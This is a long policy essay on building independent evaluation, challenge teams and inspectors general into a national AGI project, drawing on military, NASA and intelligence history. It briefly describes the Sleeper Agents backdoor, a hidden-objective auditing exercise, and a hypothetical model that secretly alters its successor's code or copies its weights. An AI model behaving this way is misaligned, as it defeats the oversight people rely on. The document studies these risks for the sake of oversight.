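During the Vietnam War, CIA director Richard Helms answered to President Johnson, not to MACV, the US military command in Saigon, which was both fighting the enemy and counting its forces. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had concluded from captured documents that MACV was failing to count a large part of the enemy's irregular forces. Many of those left out were part-time village militia, who laid mines and booby traps. In the summer of 1967 the intelligence agencies began drafting a joint estimate of enemy strength, and the CIA's analysts wanted to include the militia.

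On 20 August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander in Saigon, cabled Washington to object. The draft total was 420,000 to 431,000, and MACV had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. Abrams wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the new total, whatever explanation came with it. He also argued on military grounds that the militia had little fighting value and did not belong in a count of enemy forces.

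Helms sent his senior aide on Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon in September to reach an agreement. Carver cabled back that MACV's officers seemed to have orders not to let the total exceed 300,000. Within days he settled with MACV's commander, General William Westmoreland.

The agencies issued the result, SNIE 14.3-67, on 13 November 1967. (A Special National Intelligence Estimate is a joint estimate on an urgent question.) It put the enemy's military force at 223,000 to 248,000:

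| Category | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Regular troops | 118,000 |
| Administrative and supply troops | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 |
| **Military force** | **223,000–248,000** |
| Political organisers, listed separately | 75,000–85,000 |
| Village militia | No current figure |

The drafters wrote that the militia might have numbered about 150,000 in early 1966, but left them out of the total. A reader who added the political organisers to the military force would get a minimum of 298,000, within about a thousand of the number MACV had been giving reporters.

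People could reasonably disagree about whether the militia belonged in the count. Westmoreland sued CBS for libel over a 1982 documentary that accused his command of conspiring to suppress the higher numbers, and he dropped the suit in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict. But Abrams's cable is good evidence that worry about the press influenced MACV's position.

Nobody in Saigon could fire Helms or his analysts. He gave way because he wanted a figure that the military would sign, in wartime, for a president looking for evidence of progress. The CIA also depended on the military for many of the prisoners and captured documents its analysts used. And nobody had to falsify a number, because the negotiators lowered the total by changing what it included. Helms told Johnson in a covering note that he had considered not issuing the estimate. After the Tet offensive began at the end of January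 1968, the CIA reopened the question and argued for a much higher total.

### Submarine safety after the loss of Thresher

The US Navy gave its safety staff a power that the CIA's analysts lacked. On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of attack submarine, sank during a test dive with 129 men aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed in the engine room, and that the crew then lost propulsion and could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Later that year the Navy started SUBSAFE, a certification programme that covers only what keeps the sea out of a submarine and what lets the crew recover from flooding.

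Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan explained the Navy's system for certifying submarines to the House Science Committee in October 2003. The Navy splits authority over a submarine among a programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule; a technical authority, which sets the standards; and a safety and quality office, which audits the work. The programme manager may choose only among solutions that the technical authority has already accepted. All three must agree before the Navy certifies a submarine.

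Navy certification requires objective quality evidence, the Navy's term for a record of a measurement, test or observation that someone else can verify. The Navy does not certify a critical weld without such a record, even if the welder was excellent and everyone believes the weld is sound. An AI project that followed this rule would not accept "we found no sign of deception" unless the testers could produce the logs and show what they had looked for.

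According to Sullivan, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. In the sixty years after Thresher it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification. The Navy had put off her full safety work because it needed her at sea, and had limited how deep she could dive in the meantime. Her case shows that in the programme's early years leaders could postpone certification when they needed a submarine badly enough. We don't know whether certification would have saved her, because investigators have never agreed on why she sank.

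The programme has needed fixing since then. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of the whole system to find out whether people were still following its rules, and the following year it made the safety and quality office independent. The evidence can also be false. In 2021 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud for falsifying strength tests on steel for submarine castings. She had falsified results for more than 240 batches over about three decades, and the Navy had accepted the paperwork.

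SUBSAFE is still the best precedent for a safety authority that works inside a secret military programme and can withhold approval. But it benefits from admirals' own interest in keeping submarines from sinking, and from engineers' ability to measure the strength of a weld. AI evaluators have no comparable standard for a model's honesty, so an AGI project could copy the Navy's division of authority long before it could produce evidence of the same quality.

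### NASA and the Columbia board

NASA had separate safety staff, but much of their funding came from the programmes they were checking. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked three times during the flight for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

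The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before managers would act. Safety representatives attended the important meetings but stayed passive. Managers were also under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and NASA had sent some of them a screen saver that counted down to that date.

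The board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, with the Navy's nuclear reactor programme and with the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies military rocket launches. It was particularly critical of how easily the shuttle programme could waive its own requirements. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. It had not reviewed 36% of those waivers in ten years.

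The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Its control over anomalies mattered because foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem.

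NASA had begun a formal exchange with the Navy on submarine safety in 2002, months before the Columbia accident. After the accident, the agency created a technical authority and later reorganised it. The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Both men accepted the decision because the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

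The safe landing is weak evidence about who was right, just as a clean record of checkpoints is weak evidence about a 1% or 3% risk. The process was still much better than in 2003. Griffin knew that two senior officials had said no and why, and he gave his reasons for going ahead. The plan for the crew to shelter at the station also made the decision partly reversible. A project deploying a model that might copy its own weights could not count on a similar fallback.

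### The Pentagon's weapons tester

Congress created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to report honestly on weapons they wanted to buy. Operational testing means trying a weapon in realistic conditions with ordinary troops, rather than checking in a laboratory whether it meets its specification. The president appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation. By law the director reports findings to the secretary of defence without needing anyone else's approval, has access to the Pentagon's test records, and sends an annual report to Congress.

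The director also has a limited power over production. A major weapon programme may not move from low-rate to full-rate production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works, but it can proceed even if the report is unfavourable. This requirement did little to restrain the F-35 fighter programme. Delays to a required set of simulated combat tests held up approval of full-rate production until March 2024, but by then the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under low-rate production. An AGI project could similarly avoid a review required before full deployment by calling a large deployment a pilot.

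On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also cut off its contractor support and put a new official in charge. He wrote in his memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

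CNN reported that the office's recent decision to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, the president's planned missile defence system, had contributed to the order. The memo did not mention Golden Dome. Some of the stated reasons may well be valid, since each military service also has its own test organisation and duplicated testing takes time and money.

Hegseth could make the cut without Congress changing the law, and the director kept every legal duty. But the office oversaw more than 200 programmes, so each remaining staff member had more than four to watch on average. Contractors had also supplied much of its statistical expertise. Such an office can still send its reports on time while attending fewer tests and relying more on the services' own data. Outsiders would have trouble noticing the difference, because they can't tell from a report which faults the office missed. Six months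 before the order, the Pentagon had issued a manual for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which are unusually laborious to test.

Congress could better protect such an office by writing a minimum staff size and budget into law, but it would still have trouble specifying how good the staff should be.

### Today's government evaluators

Three government bodies already do work that a national AGI project would need. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, belongs to NIST, the standards agency in the US Commerce Department. The NSA decides which models are "covered" under the June executive order. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department.

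| Question | CAISSI | NSA | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removal and funding** | Executive branch can replace its head; $10–15 million a year | President can replace its head; large classified budget | Ministers control both; roughly $80–90 million a year |
| **Access** | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before a model goes to partners | Voluntary agreements with developers |
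| **Scope** | Unclassified tests, mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber abilities | Serious security risks, including loss of control |
| **Audience** | Commerce and, increasingly, the White House | Senior officials; developers "as appropriate" | Ministers, developers and often the public |
| **Consequence** | No duty on anyone to act | Can designate a model but not block it | No duty on anyone to act |
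| **Competence** | Strong but very small | Exceptional in hacking | Strong, with over three times CAISSI's staff |

CAISI has already faced several of the pressures in the independence test. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

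In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish again and praised its work on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models. The pause has not been total, since NIST has since posted items about two newer Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, as well as a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. When a government publishes tests of foreign models but withholds tests of its own country's, readers cannot tell whether it is hiding bad results.

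The centre's reporting line is also changing. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, adds that a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the outlet that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

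Safety testing is of little use if decision-makers ignore it. Transformer reports that CAISSI tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government blocked it, yet the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Moving the testers to the White House would give them an important reader. But the White House would probably be the customer for the model in a national AGI project, so the move would also remove the testers' separate chain of command.

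The centre's formal mission makes its position even more awkward. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists testing models alongside guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring US dominance of international standards. It also allows the centre to lead only unclassified evaluations, so the centre would need a new mandate before it could lead the testing of a classified model. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST.

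Small evaluators can borrow expertise from companies. In October CAISSI's partner Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached 67%. Models often recognised that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them, which a government tester should welcome. But Meta, which develops leading models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A government that relies on such a firm for its tests has to check who else the firm depends on.

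The NSA has money, secure buildings and some of the world's best hackers, and it works at every level of classification. But it also wants to use the models it tests, which is a problem for an evaluator. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models and would "take advantage of that", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The push for access is also meant to speed up the NSA's own purchases of AI, as Bennet noted in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (2026). TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency tried Anthropic's Mythos model on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and that, according to the Financial Times, it then explored using the model for attacks. It is unclear whether the NSA has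 used the model in live operations.

An agency that wants a powerful hacking tool is more likely to underrate the danger of keeping a model in use, or to keep quiet about software flaws the model finds, than to understate how well it hacks. This conflict of interest existed before AI. The NSA discovered a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and exploited it for years before warning the company in early 2017. After the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, EternalBlue, leaked, criminals and North Korean hackers used it in attacks around the world. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama had recommended moving the agency's defensive arm into a separate organisation, but the NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive staff in 2016.

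Hickok objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order lets an intelligence agency both test the most capable models and help choose which outside organisations get early access to them. The order requires the NSA's director to consult several officials before designating a model, but not the Commerce Department, which has the civilian testers. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration has since refused to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

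In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, O'Brien urges the NSA to cover models that companies never intend to release. His colleague Theo Bearman warns that some outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

Britain's institute has the best record of the three. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for recent models credited it with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with none. But it has close ties to political leaders and the intelligence agencies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government chose a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they get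 access to Mythos through the institute. Ministers can also change what it studies, as they did in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

All three bodies are independent mainly of the companies whose models they test. In a national AGI project, the developer would be their own government. British testers may be willing to criticise OpenAI, but they have not yet had to tell the prime minister that the country's own model is too dangerous to use.

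### The team in the running case

Suppose that the chief evaluator in the running case works for another department and that the project cannot deploy the model without her signature. She would first ask for the deployment plan. A model that only suggests code to a human programmer poses a different risk from one that can change its successor's training code overnight, and she cannot estimate the risk without knowing which use the director plans.

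She would then break her 3% into outcomes, as Hastings-Woodhouse's monitoring team would. She might attribute 2.2 percentage points to the model secretly altering its successor's code, 0.5 to it copying its weights to another machine, and 0.3 to everything else. The director's staff might propose that altered code should not count as a serious failure if human reviewers would probably catch it later. That would reduce the total to 0.8%, within the 1% limit, without anyone disputing a test result. MACV's negotiators did much the same with the militia. To prevent such reclassification, the project would have to fix its definition of a serious failure before testing began and let only the evaluator's side grant exceptions.

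An evaluator who refuses to sign could still certify a narrower use, as the Navy let uncertified submarines sail at shallower depths. She might let the model write code for testing tools, with no network connection and no access to the training system, if she estimated the risk of that use at 0.5%. The director would get part of what he wanted within his two weeks, and she would see how the model behaved in real work.

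The director could still appeal to the president, who might decide that the foreign rival was the greater danger. But the evaluator's department head may be a bigger obstacle than the director. Like Helms, the department head may need the project's goodwill on other matters and prefer a number that both sides can accept. The rules should therefore require that the evaluator's original estimate go to the final decision-maker and the department head at the same time.

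## Teams assigned to argue the opposite case

An evaluator's estimate can reach the president unedited and still be wrong, because the evaluator and the builders may share a mistaken assumption. Some governments therefore use assigned opposition, in which a devil's advocate office or a rival team must challenge the prevailing view, whether or not its members disagree with it.

Suppose most people on an AGI project believe that a model can't distinguish a test from real use. A tester would run trials to measure how often it can. An engineer who sincerely disagreed might write to her manager without being asked. A devil's advocate would have to make the best case that the model can distinguish them, even if she privately thought it couldn't. The devil's advocate would need less courage than the engineer, because disagreeing is her job.

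### Israel's review department

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had seen the build-up, but its senior analysts believed that Egypt would not fight until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Prime Minister Golda Meir appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The commission urged the government to stop relying on a single assessor.

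Kuperwasser, who ran military intelligence's research division until 2006, describes what followed in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The army's regional commands began to write competing analyses, and the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the Shin Bet security service set up analysis departments. The commission also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser, but the agencies resisted and prime ministers did not want a go-between. The competing analysis units never matched military intelligence, because only it had the means to assemble a full intelligence picture.

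Military intelligence also created an internal review department. Israelis often call it *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". According to Kuperwasser, its experienced officers criticised the analysts' work, wrote opposing papers and explored sudden, unexpected changes for the worse. Their memos went directly to the intelligence chief's office and to all major decision-makers.

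Even with that audience, the department was more effective when the intelligence chief trusted its head, according to a 2023 book by three Israeli authors reviewed in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*. Its criticism strained relations with the analysts, and it was far too small to read everything they read. By 2023 it had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that its commander held a lower rank than before.

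In September 2023 the head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged the prevailing view that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. He did so in notes on 21 and 26 September, at an annual strategic assessment session on the 26th and in a debate before the intelligence chief on the 27th, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He later wrote that both notes had gone to all decision-makers in the military and the political leadership.

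On 7 October Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. The department had been right about Hamas's intentions, but the published extracts of its warning don't mention a mass invasion. Unit 8200, a separate unit that intercepts communications, had obtained a Hamas invasion plan known as "Jericho Wall", and military intelligence turned it into a report in 2022. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that Shlomi Binder, the head of the operations division, was never briefed on it.

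The Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) notes that the military published its internal review in February 2025. The review found that intelligence officers had dismissed the plan as unrealistic and assumed that Hamas did not want a major war. A committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman then examined the military's inquiries. According to Israel National News, it concluded that the army had information good enough to raise an alert, and it listed a flawed organisational culture among six causes of the failure. Ynet's *Tensions erupt between Katz, Zamir over IDF appointments* reports that the committee also called the operations division's investigation of itself "unprofessional" and too lenient towards Binder.

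Another panel has been examining how the military handled the Jericho Wall documents. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that the panel's mandate excludes political leaders, so it will not establish what ministers did with the September notes. Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that dozens of intelligence reservists have complained to the state comptroller that the military still stifles dissent.

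### Role-played and sincere dissent

Warnings from people who believed them also failed. A September 2024 study by IDA, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, quotes a sergeant in Unit 8200 who wrote shortly before the attack that Hamas's plan was no longer "only on paper". A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

Dissent seems to work better in the laboratory when it is sincere. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues published two experiments in which small groups discussed a problem while one member argued against the majority. In some groups that member sincerely disagreed, and in others everyone knew she was playing devil's advocate. The researchers compared the other members' thinking.

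In an experiment by Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and Brown, the devil's advocate tended to make people think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew believed her argument, one the group knew did not, and one whose opinion the group did not know. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. Being assigned the role therefore appeared to weaken the argument even when the advocate believed it.

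These exercises were short, and the researchers measured people's ideas rather than whether they reached the right decision. The closest study to a replication, by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey in 2002, put 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from choosing mainly information that supported the option they preferred.

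Devil's advocacy seems better than no opposition. In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation.

Leaders also have a rational reason to discount an assigned warning. Suppose the chance of an attack next month is 2%. An ordinary analyst would warn in 60% of the months before an attack and in 5% of other months. If she warns, the chance of an attack rises to

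(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 20%

If an office with a duty to argue for danger warned in 95% of the months before an attack and in 80% of other months, its warning would raise the chance of an attack only from about 2% to about 2.4%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reader learns little from such an office's objection alone. The reader has to study its arguments, which a busy minister may not do. The office could make its warnings somewhat more informative by stating in each paper how likely its own members think the danger is.

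### Team B

Leaders can also use a challenge team to put pressure on analysts. In the mid-1970s some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that National Intelligence Estimates (the US agencies' formal joint judgements) understated Soviet strength. In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford. CIA director William Colby resisted the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

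Three outside panels received access to the agencies' data. Two studied the technical questions of missile accuracy and air defence, and the third, now known as Team B, studied Soviet objectives. Board members took an active part in choosing the panellists, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

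Team B was open about its slant in its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). It described its task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates allowed, and said its members were "deliberately selected" from experts known to take "a more somber view". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the team, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Pipes opened the meeting by handing out a board member's letter on the purpose of the exercise.

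After about twelve weeks, Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. It accused the estimates' drafters of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The accusation had some merit. Raymond Garthoff, a severe critic of Team B, acknowledges in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that for years in the 1960s the drafters wrongly assumed Moscow would not try to match the number of American missiles.

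But Garthoff finds that nearly all of Team B's specific criticisms turned out to be wrong:

| Subject | Team B's view | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Mobile missile defence | The Soviet Union would field it | It did not |
| SS-16 mobile missile | The official forecast of a small force was too low | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Military spending | A relentless build-up at a growing pace | Leaders had just cut the rate of spending, and did not raise it for nine years |

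The team even treated the lack of U.S. evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as a sign of danger, and by that reasoning no finding could be reassuring.

Missile accuracy mattered most, because it determined whether Soviet warheads could destroy American missiles in their silos. Analysts measure accuracy as the radius within which half the warheads land. US agencies had estimated this radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads. After Team B, they lowered the estimate to about 400 metres, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008). The figure in Soviet archives is 650 to 700 metres. The agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and the revision increased the error. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the silo-destroying power that US intelligence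 had credited it with a decade earlier.

It is unclear how much of this Team B caused. Garthoff attributes the changes in the estimates to new evidence and considers the team's direct effect small, although it encouraged Air Force intelligence and made some of the CIA's language more equivocal. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes Soviet leaders who prepared to fight a nuclear war while recognising that it would be a catastrophe, so Team B was partly right about the preparations. The team still has defenders, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified persist in American assessments.

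The Senate committee approved of outside criticism in principle and found the technical panels useful, but concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that it made sense to choose people who disagreed with the official view, because the aim was to find out why that view had gone wrong.

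Moynihan's argument is good, because a challenge team should be one-sided. But the advisers who commissioned Team B already leaned towards its conclusion, and nobody appointed a team to challenge them. The agencies also sent fairly junior analysts to debate eminent opponents, and someone leaked the results to the press.

The director in the running case could do the same to the chief evaluator. He could pick five distinguished researchers who think evaluators are timid and ask them whether there is a good case that the risk is below 1%. Because her 3% rests on judgement, they could almost certainly make one. The president would then hear that experts put the risk between 0.6% and 3%, and it would no longer seem clear that the risk exceeds the limit. To prevent this, someone other than the director should choose the members, and any panel that attacks a cautious estimate should be matched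 by a second panel that attacks the case for going ahead.

### The American duty to consider alternatives

Congress made alternative analysis, also known as red-team analysis, a legal duty after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Section 1017 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to set up a process and make a person or office responsible for ensuring that intelligence agencies conduct this analysis "as appropriate". The director also had to report to the two congressional intelligence committees on how he had done this.

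The words "as appropriate" give the agencies wide discretion. Section 1017 doesn't list the subjects that need a second look, protect the people who provide it, or require anyone to respond to them. An agency could comply by challenging many minor papers but not the one the president cares about.

Alternative analysis can work well when leaders want it. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had a small team re-examine the evidence that bin Laden was in the compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Some CIA analysts had put the chance as high as 95%, while the new team's estimates were as low as 40%. President Obama heard the lower figures and ordered the raid knowing that bin Laden might not be there.

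### Stress-testing teams at AI developers

AI companies have also begun to assign teams to challenge their own safety claims. In January 2024 Anthropic announced an Alignment Stress-Testing team, led by the researcher Evan Hubinger, to show how the company's safety methods and evaluations could fail. Most red teams in AI attack a model, for example by trying to trick it into giving dangerous advice, whereas this team looks for flaws in the company's reasons for thinking a model is safe.

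In its first major paper, *Sleeper Agents*, the team and its collaborators trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, and in some tests, training against examples of bad behaviour taught the model to hide it better. The paper is good evidence that the usual training might not remove such a fault. Critics pointed out that the researchers had planted the fault deliberately, so the paper does not show that such faults arise by themselves.

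Hubinger and his colleagues reported another exercise in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. A secret project that only let its challenge team prompt the model could expect a similar result.

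The Israeli department could only argue that Hamas would attack, but an AI team can often build an example of the failure it fears and let the developers examine it. This makes it less important whether the team believes its own argument. However, the company employs the team and decides how much computing power it gets. In 2025 Anthropic published its team's review of a company report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, which let outsiders compare the two. In a classified project, the leadership could file such a review without reading it.

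### A right to be answered

A challenge team with no right to a response can expose a weak assumption and give arguments to a leader who is willing to listen, but it cannot make other leaders address them. The head of the Israeli department reached the right readers four times in a week, but the prevailing assessment remained in place.

A stronger rule would require the official who holds the prevailing view to reply in writing before the decision and name the evidence that would change her mind. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for staff with safety concerns, a channel that must resolve concerns as well as report them. In September 2023, such a rule would have required the intelligence chief to state what would persuade him that Hamas was no longer deterred. An analyst might then have pointed to the Jericho Wall plan, though officers who thought it imaginary might have dismissed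 it again.

The team's right to demand replies would need limits. Unlimited demands would overload the project with paperwork, and officials would start to answer with stock phrases. A project might let the team demand five replies a year, with an automatic one before each internal deployment.

In the running case, the director expects human reviewers to catch any harmful change the model makes to its successor's code. The challenge team could plant 20 such changes and count how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers missed seven, the director would have to explain in writing, before deployment, why he still relied on them. He could promise to add reviewers or narrow the model's use, and the team could then repeat the test.

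## Inspectors general

Inspectors general are officials who audit and investigate US agencies from the inside, and they report to both the agency's head and Congress. They have a legal right to see a project director's files, whereas a challenge team can ask the director hard questions but usually has no such right. The Pentagon, the CIA and the Energy Department each have an inspector general, so a national AGI project would probably start with one who already had cleared staff.

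### The office and its powers

The Inspector General Act of 1978, passed four years after President Nixon resigned over Watergate, put inspectors general in twelve departments and agencies. Congress extended the system to the Pentagon in 1982 and the CIA in 1989. In 2010 it created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, who works inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

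The CIA already had an inspector general before 1989, but he answered only to the director. According to the CIA's *Briefing Book for the DDCI*, prepared for the agency's deputy director, he knew of "questionable activities" that had continued for years with the approval of top management. Lawrence Houston, a former CIA general counsel, still opposed having the inspector general report to anyone outside the agency, because he thought staff would stop speaking to the inspector general with "absolute candor". Houston was right that people say more to an investigator who keeps it inside the agency, but at the CIA their candour had not ended the questionable activities.

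The 1989 law that created a statutory inspector general for the CIA was a compromise. Kaiser (1989), in *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General*, found that the new office had more autonomy than the old one but less than its counterparts elsewhere in government.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president appoints the CIA's inspector general and the Senate confirms the appointment. The inspector general is under the CIA director's "general supervision" but decides what to investigate. He may question any employee or contractor and has direct access to all records of the programmes he oversees. He can subpoena documents from companies, and a court can enforce the subpoena. He can't subpoena other government agencies and has to ask them for the material instead.

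The inspector general sends most of his reports to the director first. He writes one every six months, and the director has 30 days to pass it to the two congressional intelligence committees. When he finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, he tells the director immediately, and the director has seven days to tell the committees. The director may add comments. In a few situations the inspector general must go straight to the committees, for example when he is investigating a very senior official, can't resolve a dispute with the director, or can't get an important document after trying every alternative.

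The intelligence community's inspector general has similar powers and one that matters particularly for a secret project. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the classification or compartmentation of a record is not "in and of itself" a sufficient reason to withhold it from the inspector general. A project manager therefore could not refuse a request only because the inspector general's staff were outside the compartment. But the staff would have to know that the compartment existed to request its records, and the manager could look for another reason to refuse.

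### The power to stop an inquiry

Agency heads can stop an inspector general's work on national security grounds. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* puts the Pentagon's inspector general under the defense secretary's "authority, direction, and control" in any inquiry that needs information on certain subjects. These include intelligence, sensitive operational plans and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The last category would cover almost everything in an AGI project.

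PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* summarises a narrower rule for the Energy Department.

| Who can intervene | What they can stop | Legal test | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | An audit, investigation or subpoena on the listed subjects, or access to the information | "necessary to preserve the national security interests of the United States" | The inspector general's statement within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
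| CIA director | Any audit, inspection, investigation or subpoena | "necessary to protect vital national security interests of the United States" | The director's reasons within 7 days; the inspector general may comment |
| Director of National Intelligence | Any investigation, inspection, audit or review by the intelligence community's inspector general | Same as for the CIA | Same as for the CIA |
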